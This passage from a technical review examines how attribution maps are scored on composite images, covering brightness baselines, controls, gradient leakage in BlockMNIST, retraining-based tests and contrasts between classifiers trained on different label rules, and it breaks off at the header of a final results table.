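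Intersection over union compares the same top pixels with the label-carrying half:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|T_k \cap C|}{|T_k \cup C|}$$

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) uses intersection over union to check whether maps find a patch added to an image to fool the network. If $k = 784$ and a fraction $r$ of the top $k$ pixels lies in the label-carrying half, intersection over union equals $r/(2-r)$. It then ranks maps in the same order as $r$, so it adds no information. Arras and colleagues object that intersection over union favours maps that cover an entire object, although a classifier may use only part of it.

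The pointing game, the crudest of these scores, is the fraction of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies in the half that carries the label.

The table gives all four scores for some invented maps, with $k = 784$ and ties broken at random.

| Map | Share on garment | Top pixels in digit | IoU | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50% | 50% | 0.33 | 50% |
| Equal scores on 300 garment pixels, zero elsewhere | 100% | 38% | 0.45 | 100% |
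| One garment pixel, zero elsewhere | 100% | 50% | 0.33 | 100% |
| Score 1 on every garment pixel, 784 on one digit pixel | 50% | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0% |

The second map could be exactly right for a network that uses only 300 pixels, yet more than a third of its top 784 pixels fall in the digit, because pixels with no attribution fill the remaining places. The last map has one stray pixel, and it counts as nearly perfect, no better than random, or a complete failure, depending on the scoring method.

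### Signed and absolute scores

Most attribution methods can give negative scores to pixels that count against a class. Suppose one digit pixel scores $+3$, another $-3$, one garment pixel $+4$, and every other pixel zero. The garment's share is 40% if we use absolute scores, 57% if we keep only the positive ones, and 100% if we add the signed scores within each half.

Integrated gradients scores add up to the change in logit from the baseline, so a signed total of zero for the digit means that the digit as a whole contributed nothing on this image. But a person looking at the map would see two bright spots on the digit, and absolute scores count both.

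Fresz and colleagues use the signs to define a full set of scores for mosaics of four photographs, two from the class under explanation and two from other classes. Positive scores on the first pair are true positives ($tp$) and negative ones false negatives ($fn$). On the second pair, positive scores are false positives ($fp$) and negative ones true negatives ($tn$). With each letter pair standing for the total size of those scores, this gives

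$$\text{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp+fp}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{tp}{tp+fn}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{tn}{tn+fp}$$

These definitions don't transfer well to a joined image with independent halves. A photograph of a car is reasonable evidence against "cat", but a handwritten 1 is evidence neither for nor against "dress", so a negative score on it is as wrong as a positive one. A negative score on the garment can also be right, such as on a collar that makes a dress look like a coat. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* also uses Dual-Polarity Precision, which checks the location of positive and negative evidence separately. This score fits joined images better, because both kinds of evidence should be on the garment.

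The score also depends on which output the map explains. A digit could raise the "coat" and "dress" logits by the same amount, which would leave the predicted probabilities unchanged. A map of the "dress" logit would then correctly highlight the digit, even though the digit doesn't affect the classification. The experimenter can avoid this by computing the map for the difference between the two logits.

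### Why 50% can be the wrong baseline

If a map's scores are random numbers unrelated to the picture, each half is expected to get 50% of the total, because the halves have the same number of pixels. Gradient times input favours bright pixels, and garments have more of them than digits do, so with this method the garment half would get more than 50% even if the map contained no information.

If the gradient has the same size $g$ at every pixel, the method does no better than a map of the picture's brightness. With the mean pixel values that *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) lists, 0.1307 for MNIST and 0.2860 for Fashion-MNIST, the garment's share over the whole test set is

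$$\frac{784 \cdot 0.2860\,g}{784 \cdot 0.2860\,g + 784 \cdot 0.1307\,g} = \frac{0.2860}{0.4167} \approx 69\%$$

The gradient cancels, so the result depends only on the pictures. The same calculation works if the gradients are noise, as long as their average size is the same in both halves and unrelated to brightness. A plain gradient map would then score 50%, and multiplying by the input would add 19 points without adding any information about the network. Even if the gradients were twice as large on the digit, gradient times input would put 52% on the garment.

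If the same pictures go to a classifier that labels the digit, the uninformative map puts 31% on the correct half, so the method seems worse than random. An experimenter who tested only one of the two classifiers would praise or reject the method based on brightness alone.

The 69% figure covers all ten classes of each dataset, so anyone running the test should recompute it for the images they use. In the running example, it will differ between images with a 0 and images with a 1, because a 1 contains less ink. Some studies square the scores before adding them. Squared brightness would put about 65% on the garment, based on the standard deviations in the same source (0.3081 and 0.3530).

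Preprocessing also affects the scores. Many programs subtract the dataset's mean from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation. If the experimenter does this to each half before joining, a black pixel becomes $-0.42$ in the digit and $-0.81$ in the garment. Gradient times input then gives black pixels nonzero scores, with a multiplier of larger magnitude for those in the garment. Arras and colleagues likewise expected this method's results to depend heavily on whether they centred the pixel values.

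Integrated gradients has the same problem. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) splits the method's formula into two factors, a pixel's distance from the baseline and the gradient accumulated along the path. With a black baseline, the distance is the pixel's brightness, so the garment again gets about 69% if the accumulated gradients are about equally large everywhere.

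A mid-grey baseline of 0.5 would remove most of this effect for digits, because black and white are equally far from it. But it would put grey parts of a garment at a disadvantage, and no training image looks uniformly grey. Another option is expected gradients, a variant that Gevaert and colleagues include, which averages over many training images as baselines. A black pixel can then receive a nonzero score if the same pixel is bright in other images.

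The choice of baseline can have a large effect. In Arras and colleagues' scenes, integrated gradients put 27% of its score on the correct shape with a black baseline and 71% with a baseline of the average colour. The scenes had a grey background, so the black baseline presumably gave the empty background a share of the score.

Grad-CAM doesn't multiply by pixel brightness, but its coarse grid can spread score across the border and lower its attribution share considerably. Suppose a network shrinks the 56 rows of a joined image to a grid of 7 rows, each covering 8 rows of pixels. The fourth grid row covers pixel rows 25 to 32, and the border lies between rows 28 and 29. If Grad-CAM gives equal scores to the bottom four grid rows, which are the only ones that contain any garment, and zero to the other three, then after stretching the garment has 28 rows' worth of score and the digit has 4.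 The grid alone has lowered the share to 87.5%. Linear interpolation between the grid rows gives the same figure.

Clark and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which penalizes small spills less. It measures how far the attribution would have to move, on average, to land on the correct pixels. Attribution just above the border therefore adds much less to the distance than attribution at the top of the digit. A simpler way to handle small spills is to leave out the few rows on either side of the border.

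### Controls

Since the right baseline depends on the method and the pictures, the experimenter has to measure it. The easiest way is to score maps made without a classifier. Clark and colleagues use four: random numbers, the image itself, and two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), which mark sharp changes in brightness. In one of their tasks, networks had to distinguish two block shapes placed at random positions and rotations on a smoothly varying background. The Laplace filter outperformed nearly all of the sixteen attribution methods. Clark and colleagues caution that the shapes stood out unusually clearly in this task, which would help an edge filter. White digits and garments on a black background also stand out clearly, so they would help an edge filter too.

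An untrained network of the same design, with random weights, is a closer comparison. It has learned nothing about garments, so the share its maps give to the garment comes from the picture, the architecture and the attribution method. If gradient times input scores 72% on the trained network and 70% on the untrained one, the 72% is no evidence that the method works. A higher score on the trained network doesn't prove that the method works either, because a map can change with training and still be wrong.

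Swapping the positions of the two halves controls for maps that always favour one end of the frame, but it can also change what the network learns. A difference between swapped and fixed layouts therefore isn't necessarily due to a fault in the scoring. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) trains networks on both layouts, with a digit and a meaningless patch, to test whether the layout affects the maps.

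Multiplying every garment by $0.1307/0.2860 \approx 0.46$ gives both halves the same mean brightness, which lowers the attribution share of the image itself, used as a map, from 69% to 50%. But the brightest possible garment pixel is now 0.46, while the strokes of a digit still reach 1. The image would therefore fail the pointing game almost every time, and nearly all of its top 100 pixels would lie in the digit. Because matching the means skews the baseline for scores that use ranks, the experimenter still needs to compute the model-free baselines afterwards.

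Repeating the experiment with several training seeds, which set different random starting weights, shows how much the results depend on the particular network. Scoring more maps from one network cannot show this. Clark and colleagues train five networks for each setting. Murali and colleagues found that networks with different seeds can depend on the halves to different degrees, so the experimenter also has to repeat the randomising check for each network.

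Arras and colleagues tried many variants of each attribution method and reported the best. The scores are probably optimistic, because a user without a known answer can't tune a method this way. SmoothGrad, for example, did best with 300 noisy copies and little noise. Its attribution share would have been at least 10 percentage points lower with noise in the range its inventors suggested. Choosing the settings on a separate set of joined images would be fairer, but it would still rely on known answers, which aren't available for ordinary photographs.

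### Comparing two classifiers on the same images

Scoring the change in a map instead of the map itself reduces many of these problems. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects from ten classes onto scenes from ten classes, with 1,000 images for each combination. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%.

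If $G_{\text{obj}}(f)$ is the average score that a method gives to the object's pixels for classifier $f$, with each map rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their model contrast score is

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_{\text{obj}}(f_{\text{object}}) - G_{\text{obj}}(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Yang and Kim don't just check that the scene network's maps give the object a low score, because a method that returned zero for every pixel would pass that check, and because two methods may work on different scales.

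For joined images with two label rules, we can use the attribution share instead of the average, and subtract the garment's share under the digit classifier from its share under the garment classifier. A perfect method scores 100 points, and the brightness map scores $69 - 69 = 0$.

The next table extends the worked example to gradients that carry some information. It assumes that each classifier's gradients are $q$ times as large on the half that carries its label as on the other half. The shares are for gradient times input.

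| $q$ | Garment's share, garment classifier | Garment's share, digit classifier | Contrast | Contrast for plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 87% | 42% | 45 | 50 |
| 10 | 96% | 18% | 78 | 82 |

At $q = 3$ the gradients are equally informative for both classifiers, but a single-classifier test would score gradient times input at 87% on garments and only 58% on digits. The contrast removes most of this difference, leaving a 5-point gap (45 versus 50).

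We can remove the rest by using odds. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the garment's shares under the garment and digit classifiers, and let $b = 0.2860/0.1307$ be the ratio of the brightnesses. Then

$$\frac{A_1}{1-A_1} = bq, \qquad \frac{A_2}{1-A_2} = \frac{b}{q}$$

and dividing the first by the second gives $q^2$. The brightness ratio has disappeared completely. With real networks the cancellation will be less exact, because gradients vary from pixel to pixel and may be related to brightness.

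A contrast of 50 points could come from shares of 90% and 40% or from 60% and 10%, so a paper should also report both shares. The maximum contrast is below 100 points if either network uses both halves, so the networks still have to be checked first.

### Different scores, different winners

Yang and Kim found that the plain gradient had a low model contrast score but was among the best methods on two other measures. The first, for a network that classifies scenes, is the fraction of images in which the map gives a pasted object lower attribution than the part of the scene it covers. The second is the fraction in which adding an object that barely changes the network's output also barely changes the map in that region. A method can do well on both without responding much to a change of label rule.

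Arras and colleagues found that attribution share and the ranking of top pixels put their ten methods in largely the same order. But with the signed scores of Fresz and colleagues, the order usually changed from one score to the next, and no method did well on all of them. Each score still ranked the methods fairly consistently from image to image. On mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, agreement in the ranking across images was between 0.49 and 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since scores can be this consistent and still disagree with each other, a stable ranking isn't enough to show that a score measures the right thing.

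Gevaert and colleagues compared a larger group of scores, most of which measure how the output changes when pixels are hidden, on eight datasets that included MNIST and Fashion-MNIST separately. They concluded that the scores measure different properties of a map and that results on one dataset don't necessarily hold on another. An experimenter with a joined-image dataset should therefore choose the score before looking at the maps. The contrast in attribution share seems the best default because it is the only score here that directly tests whether a map changes with the classifier when the picture stays the same.

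## Do gradient maps stay out of the half that carries no label?

Plain gradient maps don't reliably stay out of the half that carries no label. The best-known experiment, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* by Harshay Shah, Prateek Jain and Praneeth Netrapalli, used a meaningless patch instead of the running example's garment. The maps spread into the patch when the label-carrying half could be at the top or bottom of the image, but mostly stayed out of it when that half was always at the top.

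The paper tests what it calls assumption (A), that pixels with larger input gradients are more relevant to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. These are gradients of the predicted class's logit, compared by magnitude. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are built from input gradients, so they rely on some version of the same assumption.

### The digit and the patch

The BlockMNIST dataset consists of images 56 pixels high and 28 wide. One half contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other half, called the null block, always contains the same drawing of a square with two diagonals. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom half. The design imitates photographs, in which objects can appear anywhere in the frame and backgrounds contain edges that resemble those of objects.

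Shah, Jain and Netrapalli trained a fully connected network (an MLP) and a ResNet-18 in two ways, with ordinary training and with adversarial training. Adversarial training looks for the small change to each image that most hurts the network's prediction, then trains the network on the changed image. They limited the change to a Euclidean length of 2 for the ResNet-18 and 4 for the MLP. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a length of 2 is enough to turn four black pixels white. The networks reached 99.99% test accuracy with either kind of training.

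The null block is always the same patch, so randomising it would have changed only its position. They blanked it instead, and almost every prediction stayed the same, but unchanged predictions don't show that the logits also stayed the same.

The gradients of both networks highlighted the patch as well as the digit after ordinary training, but only the digit after adversarial training. The paper's appendix reports the fraction of the top $k$ percent of pixels in each map that fell in the null block, averaged over the test images. This fraction was much higher for ordinary networks than for adversarially trained ones, at several values of $k$ and for both architectures. The pattern was the same when the digits were 2 and 4, 3 and 7, or all ten.

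Noise left over from the random starting weights probably had little to do with this result. On four ordinary image datasets, the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

### How a feature leaks

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli's explanation, which they call feature leakage, is that a map for one image also highlights places where other images in the dataset have their informative part.

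A network with only two inputs shows how this can happen. Let each half be a single number: $+1$ for a handwritten 1, $-1$ for a 0, and 0 if there is no digit. The network adds them:

$$f(x) = x_{\text{top}} + x_{\text{bottom}}$$

The sign of $f$ gives the right answer for every image. For an image with a 1 on top, the input is $(1, 0)$. The whole score comes from the top half, but the gradient is $(1, 1)$. Half of the training images have their digit at the bottom, so the network needs a way to read digits there, and in this network the part that does so stays active when the digit is on top. A faint digit at the bottom would therefore change the score, and the gradient measures that change.

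A different network could ignore faint inputs. Let

$$T(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac{1}{3}\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-x - \tfrac{1}{3}\big)$$

and let the network compute $T(x_{\text{top}}) + T(x_{\text{bottom}})$. For the same image the gradient is now $(1, 0)$, which is what we'd want from the map. Both networks classify every image correctly, so nothing in the accuracy favours the second one.

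If this explanation is right, leakage should disappear when the digit never appears at the bottom. The paper tested this with BlockMNIST-Top, which always places the digit on top and the patch below. The gradients of ordinary networks now highlighted the digit but not the patch, and a much smaller fraction of the top $k$ percent fell in the null block.

When Shah, Jain and Netrapalli moved the digit from the top half of the image to the bottom, accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, close to chance. The networks had apparently learned to recognise digits only in the top half. This is a little surprising for the ResNet-18, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so we might expect it to recognise digits in either half. They explain that a network whose units each cover a large area of the image can detect position from the image's borders.

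By the same reasoning, digit-and-garment images should be an easy test for gradient maps when the layout is fixed and a harder one when the positions are swapped. An experimenter who uses only the fixed layout could miss the problem.

### What the theorem proves

Networks for real images are too complicated for a proof, so the paper also analyses a simplified dataset. Each input has $d$ blocks, and each block is a short list of numbers. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One block $j$, chosen at random from the first $d/2$, contains the signal:

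$$x = [\eta g_1,\ \eta g_2,\ \ldots,\ y u^* + \eta g_j,\ \ldots,\ \eta g_d]$$

Here $u^*$ is a fixed pattern of length 1, each $g_i$ is random noise of length at most 1, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the noise. The last $d/2$ blocks never contain a signal.

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinitely many units, and requires $\eta < 1/(10d)$. It relies on an earlier result by Chizat and Bach that if gradient descent converges for such a network, it converges to a max-margin classifier. Among networks whose weights have the same overall size, a max-margin classifier gives its least confidently classified example the highest possible score for the correct label.

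By the theorem, there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient, for every input, has the same nonzero length on each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero on the rest. (The theorem uses the gradient of the training loss, which for each input is a multiple of the gradient of the score.) The map therefore shows where signals can occur in the dataset, but not where the signal is in a given input.

To prove this, the paper constructs the classifier from two kinds of hidden unit. Let $z$ be the vector that repeats $u^*$ in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero elsewhere. Up to a constant factor, the network computes

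$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a\langle z, x\rangle + b\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-a\langle z, x\rangle + b\big)$$

for suitable positive numbers $a$ and $b$. Its gradient is always a multiple of $z$, and $z$ treats the first $d/2$ blocks identically. The harder step is to show that no other network has a larger margin. The main idea is averaging. If a unit gives two blocks different weights, replacing both weights with their average doesn't reduce the unit's usefulness and doesn't increase the total size of the weights.

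Sharing units between positions increases the margin the network can achieve. Take $d = 10$, which gives five possible positions, with one number per block and no noise. The shared units achieve a margin of $1/(2\sqrt{6}) \approx 0.20$. If each unit could read only one position, the margin would be at most $1/(10\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.07$. Training that maximises the margin therefore leads to shared units, which cause leakage.

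The theorem assumes that training converges, and it shows only that one max-margin classifier leaks, not that all of them do. But in the paper's experiments, a finite network with 10,000 hidden units trained on the five-position data had equally large gradients at all five positions.

The paper compares the blocks that never contain a signal to BlockMNIST's patch. A better match for the patch would be a block that can contain the signal but doesn't in a given input, because the patch is where other BlockMNIST images have their digit. The blocks that never contain a signal resemble the bottom half of BlockMNIST-Top, where the maps were also dark.

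After adversarial training with changes of up to 0.35 to each number, the same kind of network had a gradient that highlighted only the position with the signal, because simply adding the five positions fails under such changes. Suppose the signal is a 1 at the first position and the other four are zero, so the sum is 1. Lowering every number by 0.35 reduces the sum to $1 - 5 \times 0.35 = -0.75$, which gives the wrong answer. With the threshold function $T$, the total is about 0.25, so the answer is still right.

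Shah, Jain and Netrapalli conjecture that adversarial training on the simplified data produces thresholded units of this kind when the allowed changes are close to 0.5. They prove that the gradient of such a network marks only the signal, but they don't prove the conjecture.

### Testing the assumption on natural images

A photograph has no half known to be label-free, so the paper tests assumption (A) on photographs by adapting remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. ROAR deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network on what remains so that it gets used to images with missing pixels. If the map was good, accuracy should fall sharply.

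The adapted version, DiffROAR, makes two copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top $k$ percent of pixels in each image and sets the rest to zero, and the other keeps only the bottom $k$ percent. A new network of the same design then trains on each copy:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A positive value supports assumption (A) and a negative value contradicts it. A random ranking gives zero on average. The table shows the results for input gradients. ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

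| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MLP | Positive for all $k$ below 100% | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at $k = 10\%$ |
| Fashion-MNIST | MLP | No better than random for most $k$ | Positive for all $k$ below 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Supports (A) reasonably well |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Supports (A) reasonably well |

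The negative values mean that a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. The values were higher for other architectures. With $k = 20\%$ on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave about $-5$ points for DenseNet121, $2$ for InceptionV3 and $1$ for VGG11, compared with roughly 15 after adversarial training.

Leakage can explain values near zero, because highlighting many wrong places dilutes the map. It doesn't obviously explain why the highest-ranked pixels should be worse than the lowest-ranked ones, so there may also be another cause in photographs.

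Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that ROAR can give a good map a bad score. ROAR is based on the assumption that no useful information remains once the highest-ranked pixels are removed. But a map should show what the original network used, and the images may contain other useful information that the original network did not use and the new network can learn from.

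Cai and colleagues also identify what they call the Sign issue. Suppose that collars are strong evidence for "coat" but that some dresses have them too. The collar gets a high positive score on a coat, so ROAR deletes it, but a negative score on a dress, so ROAR leaves it in. Every collar left in the altered dataset then belongs to a dress, and the new network can use collars to recognise dresses. Its accuracy stays high, so the map gets a poor score even though it was correct. They prove that, under mild conditions, removing the highest-scoring features makes such shared features more informative.

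This part of the critique mostly doesn't apply to DiffROAR, which ranks pixels by the size of the gradient, so the collar would rank highly on both coats and dresses. The extended version of the paper (2025) says that ranking by size reduces the Sign issue. It also argues that Hooker and colleagues underrated the alternative of keeping the top pixels because they compared signed scores with unsigned ones.

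The problem of unused information applies to DiffROAR. In the running example with redundant halves, if the network uses only the digit, a perfect map ranks every digit pixel above every garment pixel. With $k = 50\%$, one new network trains on digits and the other on garments. Both do very well, so DiffROAR is close to zero even though the map is perfect. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli acknowledge a similar limitation, which is that the method assumes retrained networks learn the same features as the original. This is one reason they built BlockMNIST.

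To reduce the problem, Cai and colleagues keep the original network and retrain only its last layer, so the inner layers can't learn new features. They measure accuracy after keeping the highest-ranked pixels and after removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores, then report the area between the two curves, where a higher value is better.

| Dataset and network | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
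|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.01 | 72.48 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.44 | 20.03 |
| STL-10 photographs, EfficientNet | −0.41 | 21.67 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.84 | 21.50 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.02 | 3.31 |

The plain gradient still scored close to zero or below for all four networks trained on photographs, so the main finding about ordinary networks seems to hold despite the critique. But these scores aren't fully independent evidence, because Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to do best on theoretical grounds and treat its success as a sign that their measure works. A joined image, by contrast, lets us check a measure against a known answer.

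### Is the map wrong?

A defender of gradients could argue that the BlockMNIST maps are correct, because the logits of an ordinary network respond to tiny changes in the null block. Leakage would then be a property of the network that the maps show accurately.

The effect of adversarial training supports this. The pictures and the attribution method are the same in both cases and only the network differs, so the leakage must come from something the network has learned. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) also gives a theoretical argument. It divides images into a signal, which helps to identify the class, and a distractor, which doesn't. It then proves that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal that computes the true probability of each label, are zero on the distractor. An ordinary network can have nearly perfect accuracy and still differ from this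 ideal, because accuracy depends on its answers and not on how its logits change around each image.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli concede that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but object that it misleads people. Someone who looks at an attribution map usually wants to know which parts of the image led to the prediction, so if the map highlights the patch, they will conclude that the patch was important. In the two-number example, the bottom half contributes nothing to the score of $(1, 0)$, yet its gradient is as large as that of the top half. So the gradient can correctly describe the effect of small changes even when assumption (A) is false.

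Another defence is that the patch carries useful information. It doesn't help distinguish a 0 from a 1, but it does show which half doesn't contain the digit. A network might use the patch to decide which half to classify, much as it might use a suppressor to remove noise, and a map that highlighted the patch would then be correct.

BlockMNIST-Top can't settle which explanation is right, because both predict a dark patch. When the digit is always on top, the network doesn't need to read digits at the bottom or get help finding the digit. The blanking check is more informative because it shows that the network could almost always do without the patch, though the network might still use the patch when it is there.

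The five-position data gives stronger evidence. With the noise set to zero, the positions without a signal contain only zeros, so no patch marks the location, yet the gradient was still equally large at all five positions. Leakage therefore doesn't require such a patch, although one could add to the leakage in BlockMNIST.

Training on BlockMNIST without the patch, but with the digit still at either end, would directly test whether the patch causes gradient maps to highlight the half without the digit. If a plain gradient map still highlighted the empty half, the patch couldn't be the cause.

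For a network already trained with the patch, the interaction calculation used earlier for digits and garments can help. Let $S$ be the logit for "1" minus the logit for "0", and compute

$$S(1, \text{patch}) - S(0, \text{patch}) - S(1, \text{blank}) + S(0, \text{blank})$$

averaged over many images with the digit in the same position. If the patch helps the network to read the digit, removing it should weaken the evidence for both digits. $S$ would fall for a 1 and rise for a 0, which makes the result positive. If the patch merely triggers units that look for digits in that half, removing it should shift $S$ by a similar amount for both, and the result should be close to zero. As with any blanking check, the unfamiliar blank halves could distort the result.

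To test whether the network depends on the label-free half in realistic images, the experimenter needs that half to vary. It does in a dataset that pairs digits and garments independently and swaps their positions. When the label follows the digit, the experimenter can replace the garment in each image with a random one and compare the logits before and after. If the logits change, the network depends on the garment to some extent, and a map that highlights the garment is at least partly right. If the logits stay the same but the gradient on the garment is large, the gradient reflects changes that ordinary garments don't produce, such as a faint digit drawn over a coat.

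### Attempts to remove the leakage

More recent papers treat leakage as a fault in the network and try to repair it. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, defined a measure of leakage based on integrated gradients. If $x_N$ stands for the pixels of the null block, the measure is

$$M_{\text{leakage}} = \mathbb{E}\left\| x_N \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x_N)}{\partial x_N}\, d\alpha \right\|_2$$

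The measure takes the Euclidean length of the integrated gradients scores for the null block, computed with a black baseline, and averages that length over images, so zero would mean no leakage.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, use the same measure to test a way of editing a trained network. They take an image with an unwanted feature and a cleaned copy, and change the weights of one layer so that the original produces the same activations as the copy. The "static" version always edits the final layer. The "dynamic" version uses a form of integrated gradients to choose the layer, and chooses again as the editing continues.

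| Paper | Network | Accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (2024) | Ordinary training | 99.12% | 3.657 |
| | Adversarial training, one-step attack (FGSM) | 99.02% | 3.324 |
| | Adversarial training, repeated attack (PGD) | 98.97% | 2.313 |
| | Training with their smoothness penalty | 93.05% | 2.259 |
| Yang and colleagues (2026) | Before editing | 99.17% | 3.597 |
| | Fine-tuned on 20 cleaned images | 98.67% | 2.929 |
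| | Static edit, one cleaned image | 98.97% | 2.655 |
| | Dynamic edit, one cleaned image | 99.03% | 2.417 |

The dynamic edit reduced leakage by about a third and lowered accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points. Adversarial training with the repeated attack reduced leakage by 37%, which is less than the clean maps in the 2021 paper would suggest. This result and the 2021 paper's come from different attribution methods and possibly different training settings, so they don't necessarily conflict.

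The leakage measure depends on the size of the logits because it isn't a share of the total attribution. Halving every logit would halve the leakage without changing any prediction or the relative brightness of any two pixels in the map, so some of the improvement in the table could come from smaller logits. The measure also misses any leakage into the empty space around the lines of the patch, because the baseline is black and the black pixels of the null block therefore always score zero.

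The 2026 paper describes leakage as a network relying on uninformative features for its predictions. That is a stronger claim than the BlockMNIST evidence supports, since blanking the patch left almost every prediction unchanged in the original experiment. The editing method also aims to bring the outputs for the original and cleaned images closer together. Integrated gradients divides a difference in output among the pixels, so a successful edit will tend to reduce the amount it has to divide. Comparing each image's logits with and without the patch, before and after the edit, would test more directly whether the edit made the network depend less on the patch.

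## How do other attribution methods fare on images assembled from parts?

Searches found no study comparing several attribution methods on joined MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, so the evidence has to come from images assembled from other parts.

The closest match is a digit joined to a CIFAR-10 photograph. In *Decompose-and-Compose*, Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a network to classify the photograph in such images, with the digit as a shortcut. They computed maps with xGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, and sorted the training images into four groups by loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. On average, digit pixels scored higher than photograph pixels, and the digits' scores rose as the loss fell. On Waterbirds, the same method scored the bird above the background, so it doesn't automatically favour the shortcut.

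This fits what randomising has shown about digits and photographs. But a method that simply favoured bright strokes on black would also rank the digit first, so we can't use these averages to judge whether the maps are right.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* compared several methods on its digits and patches. All of them highlighted the null block as well as the digit, and layer-wise relevance propagation sometimes highlighted only the null block. Using a more elaborate method than the plain gradient therefore doesn't eliminate the leakage. The methods are still hard to rank from these results, because every network had the same task, and a method that marks anything with lines in it would look much like one that picks up leakage.

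### Changing the label rule

Yang and Kim avoid that problem by training one network to name the pasted object and another to name the scene. They compared six kinds of pixel map with TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class's score is to the network's internal representation of a concept such as "dog". TCAV gives one number per concept and doesn't show where the concept is in the picture.

TCAV had the highest model contrast score, with Grad-CAM a close second and SmoothGrad third. The plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient that drops negative signals as it passes back through the network) all scored lower. So Grad-CAM responded most to the change of label among the methods that draw a map.

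Yang and Kim also varied how informative an object was. They trained ten networks to classify scenes, pasting a dog into every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The dog identifies bamboo forests perfectly when it appears only there, but provides no information about the scene when it appears in all ten classes. The table shows the accuracy on bamboo forests with and without the dog.

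| Scene classes with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

Grad-CAM and TCAV followed the loss of accuracy most closely. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, and the edges of the dog stayed visible throughout.

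However, removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points in the first six networks and by almost nothing in the last four, with no gradual change in between. A method could correlate well with these losses just by separating the networks that use the dog from those that don't, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Grad-CAM can measure degrees of dependence.

In another test, Yang and Kim kept one network and adjusted a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene barely changed the logits. In one example, the logit vector had a length of 31.9 and moved by a distance of 0.2. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did fairly well, but in over 80% of images most of the other methods gave the region much higher scores when the dog was present. Yang and Kim think methods that multiply by the input are especially likely to do this, because the dog is highly visible even though it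 barely affects the logits. They question the common practice of multiplying maps by the image for display.

*Feature salience* (2026) varied whether a watermark on the images depended on the class, and found that this can affect attribution maps far less than the watermark's visibility does. The dependence clearly affected how well the networks performed and generalised, but it explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance the maps assigned to the watermark ($R^2 \le 0.03$). The maps behaved much like the output of edge filters. They also assigned much less importance to watermarks when the data stored bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones, even though this doesn't change what the picture shows.

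The clearest reversal between label rules comes from *Which Modality Decides?*, in which Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired coloured MNIST digits with text instead of garments. Each text record contained a number chosen independently of the digit. They trained one classifier to name the digit, another to name the number in the text, and a third to name both. Each classifier was a small network on top of Gemma-3-4B, a language model that also accepts images.

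The image classifier reached 95.4% accuracy and the text classifier 100%, so each must have used its own part of the input. The design is the same as the one with two label rules and independent halves, except that text replaces the garment.

Hasić and colleagues added up each method's scores separately for the image and the text, and counted an answer as correct if the larger share went to the part that carried the label. They used 100 inputs per classifier and repeated the explanations with three seeds. The contrast in the table is the difference between the two image shares.

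| Method | Image share, image classifier | Image share, text classifier | Contrast (points) | Right, image classifier | Right, text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
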